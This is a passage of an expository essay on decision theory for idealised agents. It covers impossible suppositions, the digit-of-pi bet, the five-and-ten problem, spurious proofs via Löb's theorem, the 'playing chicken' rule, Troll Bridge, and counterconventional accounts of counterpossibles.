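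Even so, p-FDT handles similar agents much better than a rule about exact copies does. Its author says that p-FDT ignores counterpossibles entirely. But in the third step the agent assumes that her response also sets her twin's, and there are at least three ways to understand that assumption when she evaluates an act she won't choose.

She may be supposing that the process she shares with her twin has a different output. If both have d, and d outputs "cooperate", this is FDT's impossible supposition. Or she may be imagining that both of them have different code. That supposition is possible, but a mapping between their actual processes doesn't show that changing one would have changed the other. Or she may mean only that if she learned she was going to defect, she would expect her twin to defect. This is EDT's reasoning, restricted to processes onto which she can map her own, and it doesn't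 address what would have happened. The restriction does help, since she will find no mapping between her choice and a lesion.

The tests for a mapping don't settle which of these is right. Running two sorting programs on a thousand lists shows only that they agree on those lists. The agent wants to know about a different output for the same input, which no list will produce. A randomised trial could compare agents with different functions. A good predictor would pass this test because its forecasts would change with the agent, but a causally separate twin would fail because she would still do what d recommends.

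The author says in a note that once the agent has found a mapping, she acts as though she had an operation that sets both processes together. He accepts that all but one of the options she considers have false premises, and that she would reach a contradiction if she reasoned about them for long enough. She stops before reaching one because she follows fixed rules about what to translate. He also admits that a predictor could exploit the method by rewarding agents for choosing their second-best option.

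So p-FDT replaces a general theory of impossible suppositions with a restricted use of them, which may be all an agent needs in practice. This approach resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's notes on scratch paper, with better guidance on what to write down.

### A bet on a digit of pi

In all these cases, the imagined change at least concerned what some agent does. Predictors can also base their offers on mathematics that has nothing to do with agents. To see why this matters, start with a version that uses a coin. A predictor tosses it. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

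0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent who has just seen tails may or may not find this a good reason to pay. But an FDT′ agent can make the comparison without supposing anything impossible, because agents who pay are possible and the coin could have landed heads.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a version, credited to Wei Dai, in which the parity of the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin. The agent must choose a decision procedure while she is unsure of the digit, but she will be able to calculate it once she receives the offer. For an easier example, suppose the predictor uses the twentieth digit after the decimal point, asking for $100 if it is even and rewarding those who would have paid if it is odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of one half, and the policy of paying then looks worth $4,950, as it did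 with the coin.

Imagining a different agent in her place doesn't help an agent who has calculated that the digit is 6 and is deciding whether to pay. An agent whose function pays loses $100, and one whose function refuses loses nothing. The digit is 6 in every possible world, whatever code the agent runs, so no possible agent collects the $10,000. To work out the payoffs if the digit were odd, she has to suppose something false about arithmetic.

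Supposing that d has a different output doesn't help either, since the digits of pi don't depend on d. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes a version of the theory in which the agent forgets whatever depends on her choice. Forgetting this leads her to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, but she pays in the bet on pi only if she has a separate commitment to act on what she believed before she did the mathematics.

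Such a commitment is coherent if she makes it while she is still unsure of the digit. She can write a program that pays even when someone shows it a proof that the digit is even, because she is reasoning under uncertainty, as a mathematician does about an open conjecture. But an agent who already knew the digit when she first heard of the bet has no earlier odds of her own to act on.

If the terms are reversed, the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. The digit is even, so the predictor also has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been odd. With a coin, the predictor could run the agent's program, tell it that the coin had landed the other way, and see what it did. The researcher Martín Soto explains that this method doesn't carry over to the digit, because the simulated agent may work out the digit for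 herself, find that it is 6, and realise that the message is false.

She could exploit this by paying whenever the announced parity conflicts with her own calculation and refusing whenever they agree. She would then agree to pay in the simulation, so she would collect the $10,000. But if she faced a bet on a digit that really was odd, she would keep her $100.

To learn what she would do if the digit were odd, the predictor would have to make her calculation come out odd too, by falsifying some of the steps in her reasoning. Soto points out that there is no principled way to decide which part of a computation computes the parity. Changing the last line from 6 to 7 might not be enough, because she could check the answer by another method. Changing how she adds would affect everything else she uses addition for.

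An agent can be mistaken about pi, so the predictor can imagine replacing the actual agent with one who is. But the digit would still be 6, and the predictor would learn only how an agent with a particular fault in her arithmetic behaves. There are countless such faults, and an agent with one of them may also miscalculate how much she could win.

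## Ways of keeping the impossible supposition

An agent who has calculated a digit of pi can't find out what would follow from a different digit by imagining a different agent. Yet some impossible suppositions seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and saying so would still seem sensible after someone had proved that P and NP differ. With a general method for judging such conditionals, an agent could suppose directly that d outputs "two-box", without choosing a replacement agent or working out whether her twin changes too.

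### A node for the algorithm

One of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts extends Pearl's causal diagrams. They use a twin prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One node stands for the output of the algorithm the twins share, with arrows to both players' acts. The agent sets this node to each act in turn, as in FDT's diagram of Newcomb's problem, and finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

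The agent needs a diagram that contains logical as well as causal connections, with her own algorithm marked on it, and a rule for how a change in one node affects the others. Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for supplying the diagram or the rule. It isn't enough to search the world for exact copies, which may in any case be disguised or written in another programming language. Suppose the other player does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the right arrows in the diagram, the expected payoffs are:

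- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

An agent who recognized only exact copies would leave out the arrow to this player and defect, as a causal agent would.

The rule for passing on changes is harder still. If the other player's program consults the agent's program, a change in the agent's clearly affects the other player's. But some players have only a rough model of the agent, and others run unrelated programs that tend to agree with hers. To say what happens to these players, we need to know how changing one mathematical fact affects another, which the diagram was meant to explain.

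More recent work still takes these connections as given. Game theorists normally assume that the other players' policies stay the same when one player's policy changes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption for learning agents that are part of their own environment, and specifies the functional relations between the agents as part of the problem. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But the players must already agree on how to evaluate what would happen if one of them behaved differently.

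### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt needs no diagram. It treats the whole environment as a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A. The agent has the source code of both, and works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome and look for an act a such that Peano arithmetic proves "if A outputs a, then E outputs this outcome".
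3. If there is such an act, do it. Otherwise move on to the next outcome.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent first looks for a way to get 3. Cooperating can't yield 3, and neither can defecting, because the twin would defect too. The agent then looks for a way to get 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its twin is or that the two programs match, because the proof establishes both. But an agent that imagines having a different function needs a separate reason to imagine its twin with that function as well.

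The method requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a usable program. The method also gives no guidance when the outcome depends on chance, or when Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove the relevant sentences.

A more serious difficulty is that, in logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so a proof that a program won't do something is also a proof that doing it leads to any outcome at all. Suppose that the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that someone uses the search to find the best act for a program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it returns Med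 as the best act.

The search avoids this mistake when it is choosing for itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the search would not choose a. Peano arithmetic would then prove that if the search chose a, it would get the best outcome, so the search would choose either a or some other act with a proof of the best outcome. If it chose a, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If it chose the other act, the "if" part of the statement proved about that act would be true, so the search would get the best outcome.

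### Five dollars or ten

This safeguard depends on looking for the best outcome first. The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen without it. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* writes the problem as two programs. The world's program, U, outputs 5 if the agent's program A outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. A works like this:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
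2. If there is such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If A searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though taking $5 obviously yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof that A can find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
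4. A does not output 10, which makes the second half of P trivially true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The five steps show that if P has a proof, then P is true, but not that P has a proof. They rely only on the source code of the two programs, so the system can carry them out and prove the same conditional. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove P. P therefore has a proof, and A finds it and takes the $5.

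Researchers call this a spurious proof, although it contains no error. The statement "if A takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, but only because A doesn't take the $10. A rejects the $10 because of the proof, and the proof is correct because A rejects the $10, so further thought won't reveal a mistake.

Telling the agent to look for short proofs first works in the simplest version of the problem, because the genuine proof is very short. But in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev points out that a programmer can add a long calculation to the part of U that pays $10. The genuine proof must then include the calculation, which can make it longer than the spurious proof. Making the agent slightly uncertain about which problem she faces doesn't help much either. If she is 95% sure that it is the five-and-ten problem, she can still make the same mistake when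 she reasons about that case.

The mistake comes from comparing acts. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* explains that an agent who accepts any act that provably earns at least $7 is safe, because doing the act makes the "if" part of her proof true. But an agent who takes the $10 unless she can prove the $5 is better faces as much danger as A, because she too relies on a sentence about an act she won't do.

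An agent who imagines a replacement has no difficulty here. She puts a program that takes $5 into U, then one that takes $10, and sees that they earn $5 and $10. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) likewise observes that if payoffs depend only on behaviour, searching for proofs about other policies in A's place would evaluate them correctly. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless keeps A, to study agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction. To put another program in A's place, someone must already have found every place where A occurs, which *Embedded Agency* describes as "most of the work". The proof-searching agent avoids that work but has to guard against spurious proofs.

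### Playing chicken

The best-known safeguard is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe", which Vladimir Nesov devised and Slepnev used in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). If the agent proves that it will not do some act, it does that act immediately. When there are only two acts to choose from, the agent does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do.

It removes the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. U's source code shows that if A outputs 10, U outputs 10. If the system also proved P, it would have proved that if A outputs 10, U outputs both 10 and 0, and hence that A doesn't output 10. The rule would then make A output 10, and P would be false. So a proof of P no longer makes P true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

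Slepnev tests the rule on Newcomb's problem, using a program that, like N, runs the agent twice. The proof system can show from this program alone that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. If it also proved that one-boxing leads to some other amount, say $42, it would have proved that A doesn't one-box, and A would one-box at once. So a system that proves only truths can't prove this. A compares the two correct figures and takes one box.

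If the agent's proof system is sound, the agent never has to carry out the rule. The rule keeps the system from proving what the agent will do, so two-boxing remains consistent with everything the system can prove, even though the agent doesn't two-box. The agent can therefore reason about an output that its own program doesn't produce without reaching a contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen proves that one simple kind of agent, which knows the order of its proof search, can guarantee the best payoff only by playing chicken or doing something equivalent, such as looking for the highest payoff first. But Benson-Tilsen dislikes the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent that could edit its own code might also delete the rule.

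### The troll under the bridge

In the Troll Bridge puzzle, due mainly to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, playing chicken itself causes the mistake. As Demski sets it out in *Troll Bridge*, crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses for a stupid reason, the troll blows up the bridge, at a cost of 10. In the version with probabilities, she is certain of anything she can prove, and she follows three rules:

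1. If she is certain that she won't cross, she crosses.
2. If she is certain that she will cross, she stays put.
3. Otherwise she does whatever has the higher expected value, and stays put if there is a tie.

The troll counts crossing because of the first rule as stupid. She can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. I then expect crossing to be worse than staying put, so if I cross, it must be because of the first rule.
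3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it does yield −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing yields −10.

So she doesn't cross, although the bridge would have held if she had crossed because it seemed worthwhile. Caution alone doesn't explain her refusal, because if she thought there was a 1% chance that she would cross for the stupid reason, crossing would still be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the proof makes her certain of the explosion, so she would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced her payoff by only a millionth of a unit.

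Experience may not help her. Demski describes an agent who learns from experience and crosses safely for a long time, then finds the proof and stops. Programmers sometimes make an agent try each act at random now and then so that it learns the real consequences, but a troll can treat random crossings as stupid too. In a more ordinary example from *Embedded Agency*, a job applicant who steals very rarely, and at random, may still impress an employer who is an excellent judge of character, so she learns little from her random thefts about how the employer would treat a habitual thief.

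One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, at least for an agent who acts only on proof. If such an agent crosses, she must have proved that crossing is safe, and hence that her own logic is consistent. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so she should expect the explosion. Demski replies that a chess player can't dismiss a move as insane before working out where it leads. Otherwise she might avoid a good move only because she thinks she would have to be mad to make it. This reply seems right for the agent who uses probabilities, since she doesn't need to prove that she is consistent before taking a reasonable risk.

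Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the problem and identifies the mistake, which is to start from the act and work backwards to what must have caused it. Pearl's method prevents this by cutting the arrows that lead into the act, but logical deduction runs in either direction. Taylor's robot, which imagines having different code, makes a similar mistake when it supposes that it goes right and infers what kind of world would produce such a robot. Neither keeping d nor replacing it is enough to stop an agent from reasoning backwards.

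In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests avoiding the problem by no longer deriving counterfactuals from proofs. The agent would start with her own judgments about what each act would lead to, much as she starts with her own probabilities. The main constraint is that if she does the act, her judgment about it has to match what happens. She could then prove that crossing yields −10 and still judge that crossing would be worthwhile, which blocks the second step of her argument.

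That constraint is so weak that it also lets an agent judge that two-boxing would leave the opaque box full. Demski thinks this is too permissive, because a clever bookmaker could profit from anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from her ordinary conditional ones. He therefore wants the two to agree in real situations but allows them to differ in hypothetical ones, such as where she has proved that the bridge will explode. He has not worked this out in detail.

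### Forgetting, different code and simple uncertainty

Leong and Taylor both think that an agent can solve the five-and-ten problem without playing chicken. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong tells her to forget everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Her expected payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when p is 0. No spurious proof can arise, because she no longer knows the source code that such a proof would be about. Leong regards playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten these things.

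Taylor's agents, which imagine having different code, can still evaluate taking the $10 even if they have proved that they will take the $5. She concludes that they don't need the chicken rule.

Both seem right about the five-and-ten problem, where U pays $10 to any program that takes the $10. But the troll also cares why the agent crosses. An agent who forgets everything except how likely she is to cross has forgotten what decides whether the bridge explodes. If she imagines different code instead, the result depends on whether that code crosses for a sensible reason, as Taylor acknowledges.

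Before adopting this view, Taylor held counterfactual nonrealism, which requires neither an impossible world nor a different agent. Under nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only what the agent does and observes. While the agent is deciding, she doesn't know which act she will take, so each is possible as far as she can tell. She can therefore work out what follows if she takes the $5 and what follows if she takes the $10, and choose accordingly, without supposing anything she knows to be false.

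The drawback is that someone who knows more can't share the agent's evaluation. Suppose an observer has already run the agent's program and knows that she takes the $10. For the observer, "if she takes the $5, she gets $5" and "if she takes the $5, she gets a million dollars" are both trivially true, so the observer can't say that she chose well. The agent is in the same position when she looks back on her choice. Soares and Fallenstein's search fails in much the same way when it evaluates the program that always outputs Low, because it already has too much information about what that program does.

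Nonrealism also doesn't prevent spurious proofs, since an agent may become certain of her choice too early. If she uses conditional probabilities instead of proofs, certainty leads to division by zero. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is 0/0 when she is sure she won't do A.

People rarely get stuck like this. *Embedded Agency* imagines someone who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her idea of how she could end up taking the $5 may be absurd, but she still sees that she would have less money. Nobody has yet explained this reasoning in a way that a programmer could copy.

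### Changing what the words mean

Most philosophers who study counterpossibles are interested in conditionals in general, not in choices. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, begin with two sentences about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. If Hobbes had succeeded, we would have been surprised, which seems true. If he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, which seems false. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the standard account, on which both are trivially true. Kocurek groups the alternatives into three kinds:

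- Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and ask what is true in those most like the actual world.
- Grounding accounts extend causal diagrams with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, as FDT does.
- Counterconventional accounts, which Kocurek favours, treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the speaker's words mean.

Huang and Wen's similarity account separates two sorts of impossible world. In one sort, gold might have atomic number 50, but ordinary logic still holds, so we can conclude that gold would still be a metal. In the other, logic fails, and "A" may be true while "A or B" is false. A world where d outputs "two-box" could be of either sort. The agent must either keep ordinary logic and give up some arithmetic, because arithmetic implies that d outputs "one-box", or keep all of arithmetic and no longer rely on logic to work out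 what else is true. In both cases a selection function picks the relevant worlds, and Huang and Wen's rules do not determine whether it picks one with a full box or an empty one.

Kocurek's method gives her more to work with. She looks for a way to interpret her words, together with a world, that makes her supposition true, and then checks what else is true there. For example, she might want to know what would be in the opaque box if d output "two-box". With an accurate predictor, at least three combinations fit:

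| New meaning | World | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| "d" names f₂ | She has f₂, and the predictor examined an agent with f₂ | Empty |
| "d" names f₂ | She has f₂, but the predictor examined an agent with f₁ | Full |
| "Two-box" means taking only the opaque box | The actual world, where she one-boxes | Full |

An agent who imagines a replacement also has to choose between the top two rows. The question of whom the predictor would have examined has become the question of which combination is reasonable. Kocurek admits that there is a vast range of possible interpretations, that people consider only a few of them, and that context determines which ones are reasonable. Reinterpretation therefore depends on context even more than replacement does, because context also has to exclude the bottom row. Replacement already excludes it, since anyone who imagines a two-boxer in her place is imagining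 someone who takes both boxes.

Reinterpretation does, however, cover cases that replacement does not. In the bet on the twentieth digit of pi, which is 6, the agent can let "the twentieth digit" name the seventeenth, which is 3. She is then imagining a predictor who uses the seventeenth digit, which is possible, and in that scenario agents who would pay collect $10,000. It is less clear why this scenario should matter to her when the actual predictor uses the twentieth digit and she is about to lose $100.

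In the twin case, the result can depend on how the agent describes the other player. If she thinks of her twin as "the other person who has d", letting "d" name a function that defects makes her twin defect too. If she thinks of her twin as "the person next door, who is going to cooperate", the same change of meaning leaves her twin cooperating. Whether she should cooperate can hardly depend on her choice of words, so she needs a reason to prefer one description, just as an agent who replaces herself needs a reason to replace her twin.

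Kocurek doubts that any one ranking of worlds or diagram of dependencies will suit every problem, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones earn the most in typical cases. A programmer would train them by giving different agents different diagrams and comparing their winnings. All of these agents are possible, so the programmer doesn't have to suppose anything impossible in order to choose a method for making impossible suppositions. The chosen method may still fail on problems unlike those used in training.
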